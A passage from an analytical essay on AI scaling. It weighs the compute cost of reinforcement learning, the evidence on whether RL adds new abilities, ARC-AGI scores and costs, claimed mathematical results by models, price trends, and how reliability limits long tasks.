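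A small fall in loss can also mean a large gain in skill. If the loss falls from 2.0 to 1.9 nats per token, the probability the model assigns to a typical 1,000-token passage rises by a factor of e^100, or about 10^43. Long tasks magnify small improvements too. A system that makes a mistake in 1 per cent of steps completes 100 steps without a mistake 37 per cent of the time, and halving the error rate raises that to 61 per cent.

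But loss can fall without any useful gain. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, imagines training a model on Wikipedia and an endless supply of nursery rhymes. Its predictions would keep improving as it trained on more rhymes, but its practical abilities would stay much the same.

In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) used chess as a controlled test of whether loss predicts skill. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters to predict the moves in human games, taught them to write out possible continuations before moving, and then trained them with RL on puzzles. Models with a lower loss on human games solved more puzzles after the same amount of RL. Loss was therefore a good guide to skill here, though the text consisted entirely of moves.

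### Ord's estimate for reinforcement learning

Developers now follow pretraining with RL on problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer, and receives a reward of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. When OpenAI announced o1, its first model trained this way to reason at length, it published two charts of scores on AIME, an American mathematics competition, one against RL compute and the other against inference compute. OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes, but the axes were logarithmic, so Ord could still read off ratios of compute.

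In an October 2025 analysis, he found that 100 times more inference compute raised the score from about 20 to 80 per cent, while 100 times more RL compute raised it only from about 33 to 66 per cent. Because the slope for RL was about half as steep, he estimated that going from 20 to 80 per cent through RL would take twice as many powers of ten, or 10,000 times the compute.

Ord rounds up a little. If a hundredfold increase in compute raises the score by 33 points, a 60-point gain requires an increase of 100^(60/33), or about 4,300 times. A later OpenAI chart for its o3 model shows scores rising from 26 to 88 per cent over a 10,000-fold increase, which implies about 7,400 times for the same 60 points. Ord's figure is therefore about right for these charts, but they cover only one competition and one company's models. They also don't cleanly separate the two kinds of compute. Ord attributes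 most of the improvement from the first reasoning models to longer answers, about 30 times as long in one example, but RL taught the models to use the extra length well.

Ord then compares RL with pretraining. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times more pretraining compute. Ord cites estimates that matching such a step with inference takes about 1,000 times more compute. Since RL needs twice as many powers of ten as inference, it would take a million times more. That figure is sensitive to the inference estimate. One of the estimates comes from Andy Jones's 2021 experiments with the board game Hex, where ten times more training compute had the same effect as about 15 times more inference compute. At that rate, matching a hundredfold increase in training takes 225 times more inference, and the RL figure falls from a million to about 50,000.

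Ord illustrates a million-fold increase with Grok 4, which xAI trained in a data centre with 200,000 processors. He says the increase would require replacing each processor with five data centres of that size and then using five years of the world's electricity. The first figure comes from multiplying 200,000 by five, and the second is plausible. The world generates about 30,000 terawatt-hours a year, so a millionth of five years' output is 150 gigawatt-hours. At roughly 1.25 kilowatts per processor, including cooling, the original data centre would use that much in 25 days. The electricity estimate is, if anything, low for a training run that lasted months, but it assumes that chips and methods stay as they are today.

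Scaling RL nevertheless took little extra compute at first, because developers started with so little RL. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) reports that DeepSeek's R1-Zero used only 3.75 per cent as much compute for RL as for pretraining. While RL is a small part of total compute, multiplying it by ten adds relatively little to the total.

| RL compute relative to pretraining | After a tenfold increase | Total training compute multiplied by |
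|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 1.09 |
| 10% | 100% | 1.8 |
| 100% | 1,000% | 5.5 |
| 1,000% | 10,000% | 9.2 |

From a chart xAI showed at Grok 4's launch, Ord concluded that the model's RL compute already matched its pretraining compute. He expected that other companies could make perhaps one more cheap tenfold increase, and would then have to choose between very expensive training and ever longer answers.

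Even expensive RL can be worth its cost if people use the model enough. By Ord's figures, scaling up RL tenfold gives about the same gain as tripling inference. Going from 100 to 1,000 per cent in the table has a one-time cost of nine times the original pretraining run. Tripling the length of every answer instead adds twice the model's original inference bill. RL is therefore cheaper once the original inference bill exceeds about four and a half times the cost of pretraining.

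Critics replied to Ord online. One pointed out that xAI's chart had no numbers either, so it showed little beyond the company's increased use of RL. Another disputed his premise that pretraining had stalled. GPT-4.5 had disappointed many people, but it used only about 10 to 15 times as much compute as GPT-4, so a smaller improvement than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was to be expected. Ord answered that OpenAI itself had seemed unimpressed, since it barely announced GPT-4.5 and soon withdrew it. Others suggested that the companies might have better RL methods that they keep secret. A sceptic responded that this was possible at any time in the past decade, and that hoping for an unknown method is not a reason to extend a trend. Models have improved considerably since this exchange, but developers disclose too little about their RL compute for outsiders to tell how much of the improvement came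 from it.

### How much an episode teaches

Ord explains the high price of RL by how little information it provides. If a model succeeds with probability p, learning whether it succeeded gives, on average,

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information. This is at most one bit, when p is a half. At a success rate of one in a thousand it is about 0.011 bits, because the model nearly always fails and the failure is no surprise. In pretraining, by contrast, a loss of 2 corresponds to almost three bits for every token. A model that writes 10,000 tokens before it learns whether its answer was right therefore gets at least 29,000 times less information per token than one that reads text. Ord puts the gap per unit of compute at more than 10,000.

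This helps explain why RL alone is so slow, but a bit of information from RL may be more useful than a bit from pretraining. Much of what a model learns in pretraining is which of several equally good words a writer happened to choose, while a reward depends directly on the ability the developer wants. Skill also doesn't grow in fixed proportion to information per token, so a 10,000-fold gap in information per token need not mean a 10,000-fold gap in cost.

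The formula does show why RL needs a good starting point. Shen and colleagues note that a language model with random parameters would almost never earn a reward, so developers always start RL from a pretrained one. They also found that each tenfold increase in RL compute added a fixed amount to a chess model's score, and that this amount grew with the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens. So the slope Ord measured for o1 may not apply to a model with a different starting point. As the total budget for the group's 20-million-parameter model grew, the best share to spend on RL rose from 5 to 32 per cent.

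### Curves with a ceiling

Khatri and colleagues, most of them at Meta, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours testing how RL scales. (A GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for one hour.) They trained models on mathematics problems and measured the average success rate R on 1,000 problems kept out of the training. It followed an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / [1 + (C_mid/C)^B].

R₀ is the initial success rate and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve climbs. With B = 2, close to one measured value, the model has made 80 per cent of its total gain at twice C_mid and 99 per cent at ten times C_mid. Increasing compute another millionfold could add only the remaining 1 per cent.

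A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run on an 8-billion-parameter model closely predicted the result at 100,000. The ScaleRL recipe had an estimated ceiling of 61 per cent.

A ceiling on performance matters more to the dynamite argument than slow improvement does. If loss falls as a power of compute, some finite amount of compute will reach any target above the floor, though it may be absurdly expensive. If the success rate levels off at 61 per cent, no amount of compute will raise it to 62 per cent, so the method is insufficient even in principle, and Premise 1 would be false for that model with that recipe.

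But some changes to the training recipe or the model raised the ceiling. In an early version of the recipe, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the estimated ceiling from 52 to 61 per cent. Letting the model write up to about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed its early progress but raised the ceiling. A larger model had a much higher ceiling and passed the 8-billion-parameter model's final score with a sixth of the RL compute. Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern at a larger scale in *Ring-Zero*, where a trillion-parameter model learned from fewer samples and reached a higher level than one with 104 billion parameters. One model's ceiling therefore doesn't apply to a larger model, though the larger one costs more to pretrain and run.

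It is also hard to tell whether performance will level off or keep rising with more compute. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted both an S-shaped curve and a straight line in the logarithm of compute to the first 200 steps of two training runs in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, and both fitted almost perfectly. When the runs continued to nearly twice the compute, the model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the one trained on mathematics and code began to level off. Predictions were less reliable for coding and planning tasks than for mathematics.

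These tests checked predictions over a doubling of compute, but Ord's figures require the same straight line to hold over factors of 10,000 or more. If the line flattens, more RL with the same recipe would be worth even less than he estimates, though a better starting model could make it worth more.

### Whether RL adds abilities

A related dispute is about whether RL gives a language model new abilities or makes it use existing ones more reliably. Researchers usually test this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. For a problem that it solves with probability p on each attempt, the chance is

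1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model that does better than another with one attempt per problem can do worse with many. For example, a base model, which has had only pretraining, might solve each of ten problems 1 per cent of the time. After RL, it might solve eight of them half the time and never solve the other two. Its pass@1 would rise from 1 to 40 per cent. But with 256 attempts per problem, the base model would solve 92 per cent of the problems on average, and the trained model only 80 per cent.

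Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found curves that crossed in this way on every benchmark they tried. The RL-trained models solved more problems when given few attempts, but the base models overtook them at tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. To rule out lucky guesses, the researchers read the reasoning behind the rare correct answers to hard problems. In one set, the base model had at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of the 25 such problems it had solved. They concluded that current RL methods do not produce fundamentally new reasoning, but that training on a stronger model's answers can.

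Several later studies agree. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got wrong before RL and right after it. Given 64 attempts at each, the base model solved all 29. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) cites evidence that RL changes only a few decisive tokens, and that inserting the trained model's choices at those points gives the base model most of the gain. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a team that cancelled a long RL run after testing both models on 30 problems, with 64 attempts at each. The base model solved 20 and the trained model 19. The sample was small, and the team had not tried recipes designed for long runs.

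One such recipe, ProRL, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 16,000 GPU-hours. Khatri and colleagues report that this training uncovered strategies beyond those of the base model. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that RL applied directly to a partly pretrained model raised both pass@1 and pass@32. The paper suggests that RL merely sharpens existing abilities when a model has already studied worked solutions. This can't be the whole explanation, because Yue and colleagues found the crossing in mathematics models that had gone straight from pretraining to RL.

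The results of Cheng and colleagues suggest that both sides have found a real effect. RL on mathematics lowered one model's score at 1,024 attempts (pass@1024) on many mathematics tests. On a planning task called BoxNet, which the base model rarely solved, RL raised pass@1 from 3.8 to 9.9 per cent and pass@1024 from 34 to 51 per cent. Adding 5,000 coding problems to the 48,000 mathematics problems reversed the effect on one coding test. Cheng and colleagues also sorted solutions by strategy. After RL the model used fewer strategies per question, but 12.7 per cent of its answers used one that was absent from the base model's 16 attempts. Sixteen attempts are too few to show that a strategy is new, because one that the base model uses 5 per cent of the time will be missing from 16 attempts 44 per cent of the time.

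Tang and colleagues observed the two effects in sequence. Their model first became able to solve more problems, then went through a longer phase of becoming more reliable on them. Shen and colleagues found that on easy chess puzzles, RL strengthened moves the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it brought out correct moves that had been nearly absent, but also reinforced some wrong ones. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review, takes the similar view that RL may unlock new behaviour near the limit of what the base model can do.

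Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a "new" capability. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) defines a model's capability boundary as the set of problems it would solve at least once in unlimited attempts. By this definition, RL could never expand the boundary of a language model that gives every token some probability above zero, because the model would eventually write any answer that fits within its length limit. The exception is a model whose settings exclude unlikely tokens. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even choosing tokens at random would work with an astronomical number of attempts, but call this infeasible. They argue that the base model succeeds within 128 or 1,024 attempts, which is feasible.

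By the standard of the dynamite objection, making an existing ability reliable is a significant gain. A base model that solves a problem once in 256 attempts is sufficient in principle, but it is useless if nobody can tell which answer is right. Raising its success rate to 50 per cent makes the ability usable. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) points out that a model can also score higher merely by finishing within the token limit researchers set. The paper counts a gain as new knowledge only if the base model finished all eight of its attempts and got every one wrong.

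RL can reinforce a rare success only if it occurs during training. Cheng and colleagues trained for 200 steps, with 512 problems per step and 16 attempts per problem, about 1.6 million attempts in total. A model that succeeded once in a billion attempts would probably never have earned a reward. For problems that hard, someone has to improve the starting model or supply easier problems that lead up to them.

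### From curves to predictions

*Will scaling work?* (2023), an imagined debate by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, makes the most explicit attempt to estimate from a scaling curve how much training something like AGI would need. Its sceptic claims that an AI able to write a scientific paper would need 10^35 FLOP of training, and therefore 100,000 times more data than seems to exist. The second figure roughly follows from the first. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so the target is five billion times larger. If data and model size grow at the same pace, each must grow by a factor of about 70,000, the square root of five billion.

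Patel explains that the 10^35 estimate is for an AI that can write a manuscript indistinguishable from a human one. Small differences from human writing add up over a long text, so a text twice as long requires half the avoidable loss per token. Halving that loss takes 90 times the compute by the 2022 formula. But this task, like Dr. Ingenia's, is imitation, and a useful paper doesn't have to read as if a human wrote it. The estimate is therefore closer to an upper limit for one route, imitation by pretraining alone, than to the compute AGI would require.

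Patel's believer replies that the sceptic has made an astonishing concession, that a simple program would have produced a human-level mind if the internet were bigger. He expects models to generate the missing data themselves. If a model completes a hard task once in 100 attempts, RL can reinforce that success until it becomes common, and the model can move on to harder tasks. The sceptic answers that nobody has shown that RL increases a model's underlying abilities. That was a fair point in 2023, but the results from BoxNet and chess now count against it, at least for tasks that a program can check.

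The sceptic also claims that no amount of jet fuel will get an aeroplane to the Moon. Like the images of the tree and the hut, this implies that the method would fail however far it was scaled. Patel's own position is closer to the dynamite objection. He thinks some amount of scaling would clearly be enough, because a model at the floor of the loss curve could automate most mental work. But he notes that many things possible in theory, such as fusion power, have proved intractable.

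In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, Marcus (2025) says he first warned in 2022 that scaling laws are only observations, and he quotes Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, saying much the same. They are right, but an observed regularity can still be useful. Patel's believer cites OpenAI's report that it predicted GPT-4's performance from models trained with up to 10,000 times less compute. The warning also applies to pessimistic forecasts. If the curves may fail, they can't establish that AGI needs 10^35 FLOP.

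Marcus has a better argument about what the curves measure. The 2020 laws describe how well models predict words, which he thinks is different from comprehension. He adds that the newer reasoning models have improved mainly in mathematics and coding, where programs can easily check answers and produce training data. The RL experiments above have the same limitation, since nearly all of them use mathematics, code or puzzles.

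Peter Coveney and Sauro Succi argued in 2025 that scaling laws make it intractable to raise language models to the reliability that science requires. For example, if errors fall as C^(−0.1), where C is compute, reducing them tenfold takes ten billion times the compute. This is the dynamite objection applied to reliability, and it is convincing if the only way to remove errors is to train a larger model on more text.

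Other ways of reducing errors can take much less compute. If a model answers a question correctly 80 per cent of the time and its mistakes are independent, the majority of 11 answers is right almost 99 per cent of the time. This cuts errors by a factor of 17 for 11 times the inference compute. Scaling with an exponent of 0.1 would take about two trillion times the compute to do the same. Voting helps less when mistakes are not independent, and they often aren't, because a model that has learned something false repeats it in every answer. A program that checks proofs or runs code can catch repeated mistakes too, but no such program exists for most scientific claims.

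A scaling curve describes a fixed training recipe, and recipes change. Hoffmann's group got a lower loss from the same compute by dividing it differently between parameters and data, and Khatri's group raised the level at which performance plateaus by changing the arithmetic precision. If someone finds a better recipe, extrapolating from today's will give the wrong estimate of how much compute a further gain takes. But a better recipe may not arrive in time or help with every task.

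Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, examined how far newer training recipes had raised the scores attainable with the same pretraining compute. They estimated the highest attainable scores on six benchmarks, using about 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026. On four of the six, limits fitted to older models also held for newer ones, with an error below 2 per cent. In mathematical reasoning the limit kept rising, so newer models could reach a given score with less pretraining. These estimates leave out RL and inference compute, so increases in either may account for some of that improvement.

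## What built systems have achieved, and at what price

Built systems show more directly than fitted curves what an ability has cost, but for most AI results nobody publishes the cost. Chollet's ARC-AGI puzzles are an exception, because their scores are reported with a cost per task. In the first two versions, each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids that follow the same unstated rule, and the solver has to complete another pair. The third version consists of small games without instructions. People can solve all three versions without training.

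### The falling price of o3's score

In December 2024 OpenAI let outsiders test a preview of o3, its successor to o1. *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), published by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC-AGI test, gives results for two amounts of compute. With six samples per task, o3 solved 75.7 per cent of 100 tasks at about $26 each. With 1,024 samples per task, it solved 87.5 per cent at $4,560 each. GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, had solved 5 per cent. The foundation had paid people roughly $5 a task, so o3's higher score cost about 900 times as much as human work. This is a small-scale example of the problem the "stack of dynamite" objection describes, because the method worked but at a price no customer would have paid.

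The dollar figures are estimates, because OpenAI never sold this version of o3. ARC Prize multiplied the number of tokens by the price of a similar product, and has since switched to a different product. In 2025 Data Phoenix reported about $200 a task for the cheaper run, nearly eight times the present estimate for the same computation. The Decoder reported that the o3 OpenAI released scored between 41 and 53 per cent at its low and medium settings.

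At the time, either of two simple extrapolations would have made a score of 98.5 per cent look hopelessly expensive. The larger run used 172 times the compute of the smaller one and scored 11.8 points higher, a gain of about 5.3 points for each tenfold increase. At that rate, 98.5 per cent would have cost 120 times as much as the larger run, or some $550,000 a task. If the error rate had instead kept falling as a power of compute, with an exponent of about 0.13, the cost would have been about $60 billion a task. Two runs are too few to determine which curve is right.

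ARC Prize's *Results* show that at least ten models had reached 98.5 per cent by November 2026. One of them, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, is cheap to run. Figures in Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) imply that it costs about $1.30 per task on a different, more varied set of tests.

The foundation documented a large part of the fall in cost within a year. In December 2025 it tested GPT-5.2 Pro, which scored 90.5 per cent at $11.64 a task. o3's larger run had cost about 390 times as much per task. The table also includes two results from earlier in 2025 that The Decoder reported.

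| System | Tested | Score on the first version | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 preview, 6 samples | December 2024 | 75.7% | $26 |
| o3 preview, 1,024 samples | December 2024 | 87.5% | $4,560 |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | about 68% | about $1 |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 65.7% | $0.51 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 90.5% | $11.64 |

In August 2026 Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B scored 87.5 per cent, the same score o3 had reached at a cost of $4,560 a task. A model with 27 billion parameters can run on one good graphics card.

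Most of the 390-fold saving must have come from better models that no longer needed a thousand samples, since chip prices did not fall that much in a year. Some of it probably came from familiarity with the tasks, because OpenAI had trained o3 on three quarters of the public training tasks and every developer since has known the format. The cost per task also excludes training, so developers may have shifted part of the expense from answering to training, where they can spread it over millions of users.

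This history weakens any prediction that a method will fail because it costs too much today. In 2024 nobody could afford to push that version of o3 to 98.5 per cent, but it would have been wrong to infer that the score was out of reach. The history also gives some support to the view that scaling leaves out an ingredient. ARC Prize argued in 2024 that no amount of extra compute would have got GPT-4 to o3's score, and that further progress depended on new ideas. It pointed out that trying large numbers of small programs had solved up to half the tasks years earlier, while ever larger language models stayed near zero. But one of the main things OpenAI added was RL on written reasoning, which supports people who had expected RL to work and counts against those who said pretraining alone was enough.

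Systems made similar progress on the second version under a limit on computing. The best entry in the 2025 contest solved 24 per cent of the hidden tasks at about $0.20 each. For 2026, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* (2026) set a target of 85 per cent within the efficiency limits of Kaggle, the website that hosts the contest. In December, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026) announced that Yi-Chia Chen, working with an Austrian non-profit, had reached 91.25 per cent with open-source AI and no internet access. Three other teams also passed the target. Entrants could start from open models that someone else had paid to train, so the contest doesn't measure the whole cost. But *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) mentions a network of only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch by its makers, that scored 35.69 per cent on the public leaderboard.

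### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can work out the rules and aim of an unfamiliar game by playing it. When the foundation released it in March 2026, no leading model scored above 0.5 per cent. In May, *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* (Kamradt, 2026) reported scores of 0.43 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 per cent for Opus 4.7. By the end of July, GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8 per cent and Claude Opus 5 had scored 30.2 per cent. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent, and by December Claude Fable 5.2 led with 81.2 per cent, according to Faisal.

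All of these scores come from the foundation's Standard harness. A harness is the software around a model that determines what tools it can use and what it remembers between requests. The Standard harness is the same for every company's model. It lets the model write notes and choose which to carry forward, but does not preserve the rest of its reasoning between moves.

The foundation also ran Astra on a second harness, the Provider Adapter, which uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. The adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations so the model can keep using them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores and the cost of each complete run.

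| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

More reasoning made the runs cheaper on both harnesses, probably because a model that thinks before it moves wastes fewer moves. The harness affected the score more than the amount of reasoning did. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra with no reasoning on the adapter beat Astra with maximum reasoning on the Standard harness by 34 points, and attributes the 99.9 per cent score to the harness.

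The adapter contains no knowledge of the ARC-AGI-3 games. It gives the model back its own earlier thoughts and a record of what has happened, and a person who forgot most of their reasoning after every move would play badly too. OpenAI had made the same complaint about the testing of an earlier model in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The ARC Prize Foundation replied, as The Decoder reported, that it avoids company-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. It also thinks that a future AGI should manage with the Standard harness. Both positions are reasonable. The score with the adapter is more relevant to customers, who will use whatever memory is available, but anyone claiming that a language model is enough by itself should use the lower score, from the Standard harness.

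Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* adds the criticism that rival developers have no access to the adapter. This matters less than it sounds because the effect isn't limited to OpenAI. Faisal reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5 per cent with its own adapter and 49.8 per cent without. TNW also describes an Nvidia harness that took Claude Opus 5 from 30.2 per cent to clearing every level.

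So better memory from one move to the next was a missing ingredient, and anyone who named it in advance can claim some credit. But at the high setting, the adapter that supplied it raised the score while cutting the cost by more than half. Models are also becoming less dependent on the adapter. OpenAI's next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3 per cent without it.

Sutton and Javed regard continual learning as one of the main things present systems lack, but Astra learned these games without any change to its weights. It took notes on each game in a shorthand it made up as it went along, recording where objects were, what each control did and which steps should come next. These games are short, so they don't show whether notes would still be enough after a year in a job.

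Astra also needed little experience of each game. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public and recorded the median number of actions that successful players used on each level. On the adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than this median on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after machines could finish the games. Astra also needed far less experience of each game than Rainbow, which took 83 hours per Atari game, though this comparison leaves out everything Astra had learned in training.

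People were still cheaper than Astra. ARC Prize paid its testers about $12.78 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed. The $18,817 spent on Astra's best run would have paid for nearly 1,500 attempts by people, before bonuses. The test set has only a few dozen games, so Astra cost well over ten times as much as a person. ARC Prize also compares Astra's cost with that of the energy a human brain uses, which is less than a tenth of a cent per game, and considers this the closer match to a computer's costs. Wages are the better comparison for the dynamite argument, because an employer who used a person instead would have to pay wages, not just the cost of the brain's energy.

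The foundation doesn't claim that Astra is an AGI. Its games have fixed rules, definite goals and no chance events, which makes them a poor model of most work.

### Whether a language model has had a new idea

In late 2025 some sceptics still said that no language model had ever produced a correct new idea. If they were right, the systems in this section would only be making it cheaper to do things people already knew how to do, and the claim that ingredients are missing would look strong.

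FrontierMath is a set of difficult mathematics problems from Epoch AI, and its hardest part, Tier 4, contains research-level problems. When Epoch released that tier in July 2025, AI systems could solve only a handful. Entrepreneur's *AI Benchmark Scores Don’t Tell the Whole Story* puts Astra at 97.6 per cent, which OpenAI rounds up to 98. These scores can't settle the matter, because the mathematicians who wrote the problems knew the answers, so a correct solution need not contain anything new to mathematics. People also tend to quote the scores without a cost per problem, and without that figure the scores are not evidence for or against premise 2.

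Better evidence existed before the sceptics raised their objection. In 2023 DeepMind's FunSearch used a language model to write short programs, ran each one, and fed the best back to the model to improve. One of its problems was to find the largest "cap set" in eight dimensions. A cap set is a set of points, chosen from a grid with three positions along each dimension, in which no three points lie on a line. The largest known had 496 points, and FunSearch found one with 512. Two years later its successor, AlphaEvolve, found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The best general method until then applied Volker Strassen's 1969 method twice and took 7² = 49.

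Both results are new, and anyone can check them. Only 4 of FunSearch's 140 attempts at the cap set problem found the record. Its developers estimated that one run with an open model on a related problem would cost $800 to $1,400 at cloud prices. If the cap set runs cost about the same, each success took 35 runs on average and cost roughly $40,000, which is less than a mathematician's annual salary.

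By late 2025, the original claim that the models had produced nothing new and correct was false, unless "idea" excludes constructions of this kind. A sceptic could reply that these were lucky finds from a long search, and that the idea came from the people who set up the search. That is a fair point about credit, but it is a different claim from the original.

The claims of 2026 go further. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, which dates from the 1970s and concerns graphs, or sets of points joined by lines. According to the conjecture, if a graph stays connected when any single line is removed, one can choose closed loops that together use each line exactly twice. In a triangle, going round twice is enough. A proof has to cover every such graph, so a computer can't establish the conjecture by checking graphs one by one, and a correct proof would be much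 harder to dismiss as a lucky find.

However, OpenAI's word is not independent confirmation. According to Faisal, the ARC Prize team also cited OpenAI's reported proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of a fluid under an outside force, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis by a mathematician working with Claude. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be among the most important results in the history of mathematics, and a brief news report is not enough reason to believe there is one. Even if there is, it would not show what the model can do alone, because a human took part.

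Experts can settle these claims, unlike most claims about AI, because mathematicians can read a proof and a program can check one that someone has translated into a formal language. If even one of the long proofs holds up, the late-2025 claim will be wrong on any ordinary meaning of "idea". That would not show that the same method works in fields where checking a new idea takes years. We can learn about premise 1 from a proof, but very little about premise 2 unless we know how much compute was used, including on failed attempts.

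### Two kinds of price

Studies of AI prices seem to conflict on whether AI is getting cheaper, mainly because some track the price of a fixed result and others track the price of the best result available.

In 2025 Epoch AI compared the prices developers charged for models that reached the same score on the same test. Prices had fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the test and the score, with a median of 50. The 390-fold fall after o3 is towards the upper end of that range.

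Prices can fall because companies cut their profits or buy better chips, so falling prices are an imperfect measure of progress in methods. In 2024 researchers at Epoch gave a central estimate that, thanks to new methods, the compute needed to train a language model to a given level halves every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. The differences within that range compound, so over five years the compute would fall by a factor of about 19 if it halved every 14 months, about 180 if it halved every eight months, and about 4,100 if it halved every five months.

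Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT estimated in late 2025 that the price of reaching a given test score falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, and that better methods account for a factor of about three. They also found that testing the newest models had not become cheaper, and sometimes cost more, because these models are larger and reason for longer.

Astra shows both tendencies within a few months. At launch, OpenAI charged two and a half times as much per token for Astra as for GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW reports that each task cost 75 per cent more at maximum effort, which implies that Astra used about 30 per cent fewer tokens per task. The two models scored the same on a broad index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, so a customer whose work resembled that index would have paid more without getting better results.

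Eleven weeks later OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. According to company figures in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), it scored 5.2 points higher than its predecessor on a test of professional work for less than a third of the cost. The price per token had dropped by only 20 per cent. If the mix of tokens stayed the same, the new model used at most 42 per cent as many, so most of the saving came from doing the work in fewer steps. In October the company had also halved the price of its mid-range model, as PYMNTS's *Google Tops AI Smarts Ranking as OpenAI Slashes Prices* reports, while the error rate on one of its internal tests fell from 53.6 to 16.7 per cent.

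Paying more doesn't reliably buy a better model. In a comparison that Tom's Hardware describes, Claude Fable 5.1 cost $12.99 per task and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon cost $7.76, yet Carbon scored ten points higher.

Epoch found in 2024 that the cost of the largest training runs had grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year since 2016. According to a press release by the company Unizen AI, Epoch later estimated that a frontier model released in 2025 took about $490 million in compute, not counting staff. The release also cites a projection that the largest runs will cost more than $1 billion by 2027. In terms of the earlier inequality, B(t) has been rising, and C(t) has been falling for any fixed result.

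These trends weaken the objection that AGI will always cost too much because it would cost too much now. They don't show when C(t) and B(t) will meet, because every price in these studies is for something a system had already done. Someone had to pay $4,560 a task before others could offer the same score for a few dollars. For AGI the first price is the one that matters, because if the first AGI would cost 390 times what any company or government will spend, nobody will build it and later developers will have nothing to make cheaper. The trends help only if the methods that make old results cheaper also bring new ones closer. The models of 2026 were both cheaper and better than o3, but such progress is not guaranteed.

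### Work that is long or hard to check

A price per attempt understates the cost of work that sometimes comes out wrong. Let c be the price of an attempt, v the cost of checking it, and p the chance that it is right. If attempts are independent, the average cost of one correct result is

(c + v) / p.

Suppose a model produces a report for $1, checking it takes $40 of an expert's time, and half the reports are right. Each correct report then costs $82. If the model were free, a correct report would still cost $80. If the model still cost $1 but 90 per cent of its reports were right, the figure would fall to about $46, so for work like this reliability is worth far more than cheaper tokens. Puzzles and formal proofs cost almost nothing to check, so progress on them may be a poor guide to progress on other work.

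Reliability has improved less clearly than scores on puzzles. IBTimes UK reports that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5 per cent of the questions correctly on all five attempts in a test of financial analysis with real spreadsheets. If every question were equally hard, each attempt would have succeeded 91 per cent of the time. If instead the model always got some questions right and always got the others wrong, its success rate would be only 62.5 per cent, and repeating a question would not help. In a comparison by Tom's Hardware, the best model scored 54 on a test of factual recall that subtracts points for false statements and runs from −100 to 100.

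Errors matter more as tasks get longer. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, times skilled people on mostly software tasks and estimates how long a task, measured by the time people take, can be before a model fails half the time. In 2025 this "time horizon" was about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but only about 15 minutes if the model had to succeed 80 per cent of the time. Models have advanced a great deal since, but the difference between succeeding half the time and succeeding nearly always still matters. If a model were equally likely to fail in every minute of work, its 50 per cent horizon would be 69 times as long as its 99 per cent horizon. Such a model, if it could finish a 16-hour task half the time, would reach 99 per cent only on tasks of about 14 minutes.

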